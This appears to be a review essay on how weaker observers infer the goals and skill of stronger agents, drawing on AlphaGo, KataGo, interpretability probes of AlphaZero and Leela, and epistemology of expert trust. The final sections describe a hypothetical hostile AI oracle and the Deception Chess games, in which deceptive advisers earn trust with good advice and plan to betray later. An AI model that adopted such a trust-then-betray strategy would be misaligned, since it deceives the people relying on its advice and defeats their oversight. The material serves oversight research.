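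The researchers compared these judgments with three models of a player. The first looks one move ahead and checks whether the move helps its own plans or blocks the opponent's. The second searches about five moves ahead and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way. The third moves at random. The researchers measured the mismatch between each model's probabilities and people's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The one-step model's mismatch was 0.15 smaller than the deeper model's and 0.09 smaller than the random model's. The deeper model therefore matched people's predictions worse than the random model did, partly because it often put most of its probability on a few strong moves that beginners find counterintuitive.

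Looking one step ahead was sensible here, because the players in the recordings were beginners too, and the one-step model predicted beginners' moves better than the other two models did. If people used the same method on a much stronger player, they would give low probabilities to many of the moves that make that player strong. The experiment doesn't show whether people would use this method on an expert, since they might look further ahead if they knew they were watching one.

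People with no experience of these games could forecast results fairly well. Another 238 people read the rules and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. For the 78 games that the researchers could solve, these estimates accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the results of perfect play, although the participants surely did not know what perfect play would look like.

Direct tests of whether people can predict the moves of a much stronger program seem to be very rare. Most research on move prediction is about programs that predict people. Other experiments have given grandmasters puzzles based on AlphaZero's play, or tested whether weak players can follow strong advice, but those are different tasks. It would be easy to ask players of different ratings to assign probabilities to an engine's possible moves and also say what they would play themselves. Comparing the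 two would show whether they knew anything about the engine beyond their own idea of a good move.

### Move 37

The best-known case of a program surprising its observers comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players then thought wise so early in a game. According to an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the move broke rules Go players learn as children, and some were so shocked that they thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake.

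They knew that AlphaGo was trying to win and were puzzled only about how the move would help. The RandomBlue example implies that an observer should rate a surprising move more highly if a stronger player made it. A professional would reasonably have called the same move a mistake if a student had made it. But this principle helps only observers who already believe the player is stronger, and in 2016 AlphaGo's superiority was far from obvious. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that AlphaGo reached this level a decade before many experts had thought possible. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one, and the move is now a standard part of Go knowledge.

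### What Go players learned from programs

Professionals soon began to train with such programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one of them, KataGo, to grade 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years but rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

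Players seem to have learned something general about which moves work, rather than only memorising the program's moves without understanding them. About 40 per cent of all the moves in the study matched KataGo's first choice, but quality also improved among the other 60 per cent, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. It improved in moves 21 to 50 as well, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have left all previously recorded sequences. Moves that nobody had played before improved most. Before AlphaGo, they were 0.61 points worse than familiar moves on the researchers' index of quality, but afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. However, the researchers used KataGo to grade the moves, so some of the improvement may only mean that players now choose more of the moves it rates highly, including any it overrates.

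Other studies suggest that AlphaGo's influence was more gradual or less lasting. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This complexity began to increase after 2008, when an earlier generation of Go programs was improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Players still find complex positions harder than programs do, and in balanced games their error rate rises through the late middlegame while the programs' stays low. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that the disruption from superhuman programs was modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded games. Play could still have improved, since players can find better openings and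 then settle on them.

A program's moves remain hard to guess even for people who study it closely. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train with programs like KataGo every day, and Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the AI's preferred move a little over 37 per cent of the time. The website Live in the Future uses Korean league data to put the average for professionals at 28.5 per cent. These rates may be lower than the 40 per cent in the historical study because that study covered only the first 60 moves of each game.

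### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the champion Shin Jin-seo played three games of Go against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which gave him a head start of about 18 points. In Frank Lantz's interview *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that Shin lost the first game after misinterpreting a single move. KataGo placed its first stone in a very unusual spot, and Shin took this as a sign that the program would play moves designed to exploit him rather than the best moves. He therefore played too defensively, and then too aggressively as he tried to recover.

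His suspicion was reasonable. KataGo has a handicap mode that plays more aggressively, on the assumption that its opponent can't search as deeply, and Morse also thought at first that this mode was on. But Morse later says that the organisers had turned down some of those features for the match, so the suspicion was probably wrong. Both men knew that the program was trying to win, but they seem to have misjudged its planner, the way it would go about winning.

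In the second game, Shin Jin-seo chose one of the longest and most complicated standard opening sequences in Go, which fills a whole corner of the board. He could follow KataGo through this sequence because he had studied the program beforehand and memorised the correct replies. Vinge's Principle excludes this kind of machine aid. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

Judging by past results, an observer would probably have expected Shin Jin-seo to lose the match. Morse says that FineArt, another strong Go program, wins about 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. If Shin Jin-seo had a 10 per cent chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would be about 3 per cent. But players in those casual games have only a minute per move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), reports that Shin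 Jin-seo had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. A forecast based on a measured capability gap can therefore fail if different conditions change the gap.

The newspaper also reports that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, its opponent assumes that it has already worked out what to do next. Strong players therefore try to avoid fights altogether. This is usually wise, but KataGo sometimes misreads very complicated fights, according to Morse. An opponent who always assumes that it has an answer will never punish those mistakes.

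## Extracting a self-taught chess program's concepts

Shin Jin-seo could see only KataGo's moves when he misread its first stone. Researchers can sometimes also record what happens inside a program while it chooses a move. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a score between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. A search then plays out possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. The network processes a position in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone who can read these numbers has much more evidence than a spectator, but the numbers aren't labeled with concepts such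 as "king safety".

### Reading familiar ideas

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that chess players already have, such as material advantage or the threat of checkmate. They wrote each idea as a small computer function that gives the right answer for any position. Then they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to get the same answer from the activations of a single layer:

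estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The z's are the layer's activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from 50,000 to 100,000 positions. If such a simple formula works on new positions, the layer already contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

Many probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network but well on the trained one, so AlphaZero had learned these concepts on its own. The researchers also calculated how much each extra piece added to AlphaZero's score for a position and got roughly the piece values that beginners learn.

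A probe shows that information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. Probing can also find only ideas that people already have. For many of these ideas, the probes' accuracy rose through the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off or fell. When the researchers broke the activations down into components without using a list of human ideas, they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers. Both results made the later layers the obvious place to look for any ideas of AlphaZero's own.

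### From rejected moves to a concept vector

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that the self-taught chess program AlphaZero had learned. A 2023 preprint of the study, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, gives some further details.

Their method uses the record of AlphaZero's search, which includes the line of play it preferred and others it rated lower. The researchers assumed that a plan promotes some concept, which should therefore be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a lower-rated one.

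They represent the idea as a concept vector, a list of weights with one for each activation in a layer. To find it, a computer makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible, subject to the condition that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the set of activations t steps into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the set at the same step in a rejected line. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Keeping the total size of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector uses only a few activations.

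Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move, they are 4, 7 and 2 in the preferred line and 5, 3 and 2 in the rejected line. After two moves, they are 6, 8 and 1 in the preferred line and 6, 2 and 3 in the rejected line. The vector (0, 1, 0) picks out only the second activation, which is 7 against 3 after one move and 8 against 2 after two, so it meets the condition both times. The vector (1, 0, 0) picks out only the first activation and fails after one move, because 4 is less than 5.

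For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also compared the preferred line with alternatives that branched off later, which put more constraints on the vector.

Many vectors will meet all the conditions, just as many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 activations, while a ten-move plan and a few rejected lines supply only dozens of conditions. A vector of zeros also satisfies the formula as printed, so the working version presumably requires some minimum difference. Preferring the smallest vector is a form of Occam's razor, but that vector may not represent an idea AlphaZero uses. The researchers therefore needed a separate test of whether a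 vector represented a meaningful concept.

### Two filters

Their main test was whether the concept could be taught. For each vector they collected prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines meet the same conditions. If the vector stands for a real idea, studying some of its prototypes should help a weaker player find AlphaZero's moves in the rest.

The weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero. The researchers took the latest saved version that chose the same best move as the final one in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained this version, the student, to copy the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

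Students who trained on prototypes improved much more, even when the test used random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers had already limited their search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version's expected score against the other is only 0.61, so they differ in something AlphaZero learned late. They then ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reproduce it more accurately than an equal number of human patterns. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts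 that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty test is suggestive but not conclusive. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns, 5 per cent more than the 7,857 from human games. But the network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may just represent those games in finer detail.

The teachability filter also limits what anyone can conclude from later success in teaching people. It discards any idea that AlphaZero uses but its weaker version can't learn from examples, and those are probably the ideas a weaker observer would have the most trouble with. But many of the rejected vectors probably stood for nothing, or for something that occurs in a single position, so the 97.6 per cent is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

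### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts. The players took a first test with four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then took a second test with new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. According to the preprint, the players worked at home, with two hours for each test and one hour for study. An answer with the right move but the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

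In one example, White's pieces are aimed at Black's king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps an advantage. In another, a grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. Several moves later it gives up its queen for two lesser pieces. The sacrifice works because the pawn push has weakened Black's king. Without the pawn push, White would be losing.

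The table shows the results in the published paper, with percentages worked out from the counts.

| Grandmaster | Concepts | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint reports only percentages, which match these counts except for the fourth player's second score. The preprint gives that score as 44 per cent, or 7 of 16. The published paper gives it as 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles, not 15. The overall result is therefore 24 of either 51 or 52, and the difference is trivial.

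The paper also says that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total fits 12 or 16 puzzles in each of the three phases, so it counts the first set twice, and each player attempted about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

These were hard positions even for world champions. Players rated around 2700 choose a strong program's top move 56 per cent of the time in ordinary games. These four found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles at first and in just under half after studying.

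Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper's standard error for this average, 0.12, seems to be a mistake. Given these counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the printed figure. That is probably still statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker.

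### What the grandmasters may have learned

The grandmasters had no control group, which is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Some student networks were trained on random positions, which showed how much of the improvement came from general practice, but there was no similar check for the grandmasters. A player who gets all 12 puzzles wrong, as the first one did, and then sees the solutions may learn only that the obvious move is wrong in this kind of test. This would raise the player's score on any puzzles of the same type, whether or not the puzzles shared a concept.

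Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They argue that this is less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but these players scored only 25 per cent on the first test despite that habit. Shin, Kim and colleagues found that Go professionals also improved after AlphaGo. Those professionals did so by studying programs, without using concept vectors. A fair control group would study AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard puzzles that share no concept. AlphaZero is not public, but the study's puzzles are, so other researchers could reuse them.

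The study also had only four players. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving, and one player improved by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept, which seems right.

The scores may understate what the players noticed. The preprint reports cases of "overthinking", in which a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move but then decided against it. These players gave the right move too little weight, so weighing the options more carefully might have helped them, though it wouldn't help a player who never thought of the move. The researchers could have told these two kinds of failure apart by asking for probabilities instead of a single move.

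Finding AlphaZero's moves is also different from stating its ideas. The concept behind the queen's retreat to c1 is roughly to move pieces dynamically across the whole board, but the researchers warn that any such label oversimplifies. They compared the vector for the concept behind the bishop move to g5 with those of familiar ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. One grandmaster's score on that concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. The player may have learned to pursue a subgoal that neither the player nor the researchers could describe exactly.

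### Are the deeper layers alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, adapted the concept-vector method to test whether human ideas can still be detected in a network close to the point where it chooses its move. Their network plays at a rating of 2750 without search. It learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated, so unlike AlphaZero it is not self-taught. The researchers tested six ideas that experts had labelled in a standard set of positions, including knight outposts (secure squares for a knight in enemy territory) and control of the centre.

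The probes detected these ideas with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but usually with only 50 to 65 per cent by the 15th of 18 layers. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the layers that matter most for strong play represent chess in an increasingly alien way.

A less dramatic explanation is that a network may use control of the centre to evaluate a move and then retain only the evaluation. The probes may also have had too little data. The whole set contains 1,500 positions, while McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on at least 50,000. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe, which received the most activations, did worst, scoring 57 to 67 per cent on ordinary chess, as one would expect if there were too few examples.

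A second test used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there, which suggests they had partly learned familiar arrangements of pieces instead of the general idea. The paper describes the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but its table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of the deeper layers. It studies Maia-3, a newer version of the program that imitates human players. As its title indicates, the model uses deeper layers when its skill setting is raised, so those layers probably hold much of what distinguishes strong play from weak.

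*Chessformer* (2026) reports that features inside Maia-3 are easy to interpret and cover many chess ideas. Each feature is a pattern of activity that a second network has learned to pick out, with only a few features active at a time. To avoid cherry-picking, the paper presents the first 20 features from each layer. However, Maia-3 learned from human games, so it is likely to contain some human ideas.

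Leela, which learned by self-play like AlphaZero, is a better test. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits Leela's network into features and, for some of them, gives an explicit rule for what each seems to detect. It then measures precision, the share of a feature's activity that fits the rule, and recall, the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature.

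| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| A capture of an enemy piece by a pawn | 97% | 87% |
| An exchange of queens | 75% | 50% |
| A square where the queen or a rook could give checkmate | 65% | 75% |
| A check that will cost a rook or queen | 72% | 12% |

Human descriptions fit the simple features perfectly and the tactical ones only in part. The checkmate feature is in a late layer, so a chess player can recognise at least some of what the network computes there. The researchers chose which features to include in the table, so the table doesn't show how many others are hard to describe.

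### Explaining moves from the outside

An observer might not need to look inside the program. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another using only the positions that each move leads to. Like Schut and colleagues, they compare preferred lines with rejected ones, but they look for differences on the board instead of in the network.

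They show a language model four positions that follow the better move and four that follow the worse one, and ask it for features that distinguish the two groups. They then test each proposed feature on 24 new positions. Eight follow the better move, eight follow the worse one, and eight are near misses, in which play began with the better move but a later mistake lost the advantage. A feature's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

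Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, scored 3.1 per cent. One of its explanations was that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the examples but also of every near miss. Press and Golubev then had the model propose features one at a time and kept only those that occurred more often in winning than in losing positions, among 200,000 positions in total. Choosing explanations from this list raised Fable 5's score to 29.6 per cent. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 59.9 per cent of comparisons, though the margin of error (48.5 to 70.9 per cent) includes an even split.

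An explanation that fits a handful of positions is therefore easy to find but usually wrong, even when a very capable language model proposes it. The near misses are a demanding test because they share most of their features with the successes. Schut and colleagues tested concept vectors on prototypes but not on deliberate near misses, which would be interesting to try. A good score still wouldn't show that an explanation matches what happens inside the engine, which Press and Golubev say they don't measure.

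### Subgoals within a known goal

Schut and colleagues distinguish the final goal of AlphaZero's plans, which is always to get the best result, from the more specific goals of a particular plan. The concepts they recovered are specific goals. Provoking a pawn to h6 and regrouping on the queenside are subgoals, and an observer can understand them only by knowing what they are for. The grandmasters could appreciate the queen sacrifice because they knew that AlphaZero was trying to win.

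The researchers also had nearly complete access to the program. They could read every activation, see which lines the search had rejected, load earlier versions of the program and give it any position.

With this access, the researchers could probably have discovered AlphaZero's final goal if they hadn't already known it. Provoking a pawn to h6 is worth doing only in certain positions, but in every position the search favours lines with a high score. A quantity that the program always acts to increase is a good candidate for its final goal, or for an estimate of how well it is achieving that goal. Lin and colleagues found a feature in Leela that is active across the whole board mainly when the predicted score is above 0.8. An observer who didn't know what the score meant could compare it with the results of thousands of games.

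But this would work because AlphaZero's designers gave it a separate score for the expected result and a search that favours moves with high scores. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem was how to divide an agent's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, and that division is largely built into AlphaZero. People who audit language models may not find such a score, or a record of rejected plans to compare with the chosen one.

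Access to the internals can still help to separate aims from mistakes. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Without search, Leela's network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers switched features off, measured how the probabilities changed, and traced the checkmate's low probability to an excessive emphasis on defence around the pawn on g2. The network had also registered the bishop that supports the checkmate. This looks much more like a local error than a goal of prolonging the game, although calling the emphasis excessive assumes that Leela is trying to win.

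Even "trying to win" only roughly describes AlphaZero's goal. It learned by playing against itself, so it evaluates positions as if its opponent were equally strong. A human player also hopes that the opponent will get tired, run short of time or make a mistake. In one of the preprint's puzzles, AlphaZero forces a draw where a person might well have played on in the hope of a blunder, and the researchers attribute its choice to this difference in objectives. The two goals lead to the same moves in most positions, so a spectator could watch many games before noticing the slight difference.

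## Choosing between advisers whose advice one cannot check

Most people who depend on a stronger agent cannot look inside it, but they can often hear it explain itself. For example, a patient may listen to two doctors who disagree, or a chess player may get three different suggestions for the next move. The adviser is the agent, and the listener is the observer, who has to judge both whether the adviser can give good advice and whether the adviser wants to. This is an everyday version of the problem of separating an agent's goals from its skill, because bad advice can look the same whether the adviser is incompetent or dishonest.

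### The novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over another when they contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and will not become an expert in time to choose between them. So the novice cannot judge experts the way they judge each other, by comparing a colleague's claims with what they already believe.

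Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell too. A statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one.

He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. He is mainly interested in expertise, but the list can also be sorted by what each kind shows about an expert's aims.

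| Evidence | Bearing on ability | Bearing on aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts' arguments | Moderate | Slight, since a clever liar can argue well |
| Agreement from other experts | Strong if they formed their views separately | Some, if they have different interests |
| Ratings and credentials | Fairly strong | Slight |
| Interests and biases | Slight | Direct evidence of a motive |
| Track record | Strong | Strong, but only for situations like the past ones |

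A novice can learn something from a debate without understanding it. If one expert replies to every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, because lawyers can coach a witness to sound well informed. These signs don't reveal much about an expert's aims, since an expert who wants to mislead the novice also benefits from knowing the subject well.

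Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't show that anybody lied. Researchers can be sincere and still lean toward their sponsor, and companies may fund studies of the drugs that look most promising. A motive is also only a reason to expect a certain goal, and many people with a motive to cheat don't. (Economists have studied what customers can infer about an expert's honesty from prices and incentives.)

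Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A car owner who cannot diagnose a fault can still see that the car runs again after the repair. An expert who keeps getting such things right is unlikely to be guessing, because there are so many possible wrong answers. Such an expert must also have been willing to give the right answer, so a good record is evidence of both ability and honesty. But an adviser with a hidden goal may give good advice for years while waiting for a more valuable chance to betray. Records are also often unavailable, for example to a juror listening to two expert witnesses.

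### When agreement counts

It seems natural to side with the larger group of experts. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why this can be a mistake. Suppose an expert, X, believes some claim H. Learning this multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If the novice then learns that a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds change by a further factor of

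P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have had some chance of catching a mistake by X.

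For example, suppose the novice starts out thinking H is 50 per cent likely, and each expert is right 80 per cent of the time. When X endorses H, the probability rises to 80 per cent. If Y has investigated separately and agrees, it rises to 94 per cent, but it stays at 80 per cent if Y and any number of others simply follow X.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if followers choose their leader carefully. When many people have each checked a guru's record before joining, their support is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if they now repeat everything the guru says.

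The same reasoning applies to advisers' aims. Two advisers secretly working for the same side should count as one, but agreement between advisers with opposite aims is valuable. If a chess player knows that at least one of three advisers is honest, and all three recommend the same move, then an honest adviser thinks the move is good. The player doesn't need to know which one is honest.

### Fields without a test

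Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, agrees that track records are the most promising evidence but points out that novices cannot assess them in some fields. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, but most people cannot tell a good proof in number theory from gibberish. Nguyen calls a field "subtle" if it has no test that outsiders can use.

A subtle field may still be linked to one with a visible test. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such links a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise another expert. His most likely examples are morality and art. He adds that high finance before the mortgage crash may have worked like one for a time, because outsiders found it so hard to check.

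Complete novices are helpless on a cognitive island, but people who know a little can recognise better judgements than their own, even ones they couldn't have reached alone. A friend may regularly reach in a moment the conclusions that take them a month. A teacher may keep producing arguments that change their minds, or a companion in a gallery may point out details that they had missed and now see are important.

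But they are still using their own judgement to choose advisers. If that judgement is badly wrong, they will choose advisers who share their errors, and those advisers will make them more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and thinks that even careful, sincere people can get trapped in one.

A visible test shows whether advice worked, but when the advice fails, the result alone doesn't show whether the adviser meant it to. If a car breaks down again after a repair, the mechanic may have been dishonest or just incompetent.

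### Recognising somebody better

Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested whether people need skill to recognise skill. In the third study of *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), 84 Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the 17 students who scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 who scored in the top quarter. Each graded five other students' tests by estimating how many answers were right.

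| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation between grades and true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error over five tests | 17.4 questions | 9.2 questions |
| Own percentile on the test, estimated before grading | 61 | 70 |
| Own percentile on the test, estimated after grading | 65 | 80 |
| True percentile | 10 | 89 |

The grades the weaker students gave were off by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the stronger students. Seeing better answers than their own didn't lower the weaker students' opinion of themselves. But the grades they gave had some relation to the true scores, so they could recognize skill to some extent.

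A simple model shows why weak graders might do better than chance but still do badly. Suppose a grader marks an answer right whenever it matches their own. The weaker students got 9.2 questions right on average and the stronger ones 16.4, and each question had five possible answers. If mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, a weak grader will give a strong student about 8 points and a weak student about 6. The strong student still scores higher, but a true difference of about 7 points shrinks to about 2, which noise could easily hide. A strong grader using the same method would find a difference of between 5 and 6 points.

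Real mistakes are not independent, because some questions are hard for everybody. The students may also have used a better method. Still, the model matches how weaker observers usually infer goals, which is by asking what they would have done themselves.

The fourth study suggests that a little training can make people much better at judging their own answers. After a short lesson on logic problems, students who had scored in the bottom quarter correctly judged whether their answers were right or wrong on 9.3 problems out of 10, compared with 3.5 for similar students who had not had the lesson.

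Most later criticism concerns how people rate themselves. Scientific American points out that on a 20-question logic test in the same paper, the weakest quarter got about 10 right and the strongest about 17, while both groups estimated about 14. If everyone guesses near the middle, weak students will overestimate themselves and strong ones will underestimate themselves, even if neither group particularly lacks insight. This explanation doesn't apply directly to the grading of other people's tests, but that result comes from only 36 students, who graded five tests each. It also isn't evidence about inferring aims, because none of the test-takers was trying to deceive the graders.

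### An adviser who may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a chess player gets advice from an oracle, an AI that can act only by sending messages. The oracle plays far better than the player or the opponent. A random draw determines whether it wants the player to win or lose. The player knows the odds of each type of oracle but not which one they have.

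The researchers wanted to know when a player should listen. They note that someone who cannot evaluate advice at all should still sometimes follow an oracle that is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of N doors and only the oracle knows which, its advice is worth taking whenever the chance that it is friendly is greater than 1/N. A player in a nearly hopeless position has little to lose either. A short formula covers both cases. Following the advice is better than ignoring it if

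p > (w₀ − w_b) / (w_f − w_b)

where p is the probability that the oracle is friendly, w₀ is the player's chance of winning without advice, and w_f and w_b are the chances of winning by following a friendly and a hostile oracle.

If these chances are 50, 90 and 10 per cent, p has to be above 50 per cent. If the player's chance without advice is instead 12 per cent, p only has to be above 2.5 per cent.

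A player who understands some of the advice can reject obvious blunders. If that raises the chance of winning with a hostile oracle from 10 to 30 per cent, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 per cent. But a weak player will also reject some brilliant moves that look like blunders. If that also lowers the chance of winning with a friendly oracle from 90 to 70 per cent, the threshold returns to 50 per cent.

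Miller and colleagues expect both kinds of oracle to find the task hard. A hostile oracle must eventually recommend a bad move, but an obvious one would reveal its hostility. If it builds trust with good moves, the player may reach a position strong enough to win without further help. A friendly oracle has to avoid correct moves that look absurd, and a hostile oracle can copy anything it says.

The paper proposes training the player, both oracles and the opponent by having them play huge numbers of games, and then letting people take the player's place. It doesn't report any games. It also suggests letting the two oracles argue in front of the player, which is similar to the debates researchers have since run between language models.

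### Deception Chess

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first of two games that tried a small version of this problem, following up a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faced a computer opponent that would normally win, and three stronger players gave the weak player advice in a group chat. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know which was which.

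| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500 to 1600 | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, probably 1200 to 1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's verdict | 70 per cent sure that a liar was the honest adviser | Identified both liars |

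In the first game, Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam and aphyer were the liars. Based on the estimated ratings, Alex's expected score against Komodo was about 0.09 without help, while a player as strong as the advisers would have had an expected score of about 0.85. Alex won, but thought aphyer was probably the honest adviser.

The 21st move shows how this happened. Zane, the honest adviser, recommended moving the queen to d5. Aphyer, the dishonest one, privately agreed, but warned that the queen might get trapped there and suggested that Zane was plotting to help the opponent. Alex believed this and played a quieter move. When the players checked the game with a chess engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped, so the danger Aphyer made up had saved Alex from Zane's mistake.

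Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, win Alex's trust, and betray him later, but the opponent played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. Aphyer's advice was about as good as an honest player's, so it contained hardly any evidence of what aphyer wanted. Adam was more aggressive and did more damage. On the 17th move he suggested a pawn advance that was Alex's first big mistake, and Zane didn't see the problem in time to object.

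Alex had concentrated on judging moves instead of advisers. He took it as a strong sign when all three agreed, and he avoided anything that looked risky. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one himself. His caution hurt him on the 30th move, when Zane suggested a pawn push that would have led to a simple win. The group was suspicious of it because it looked like a sacrifice.

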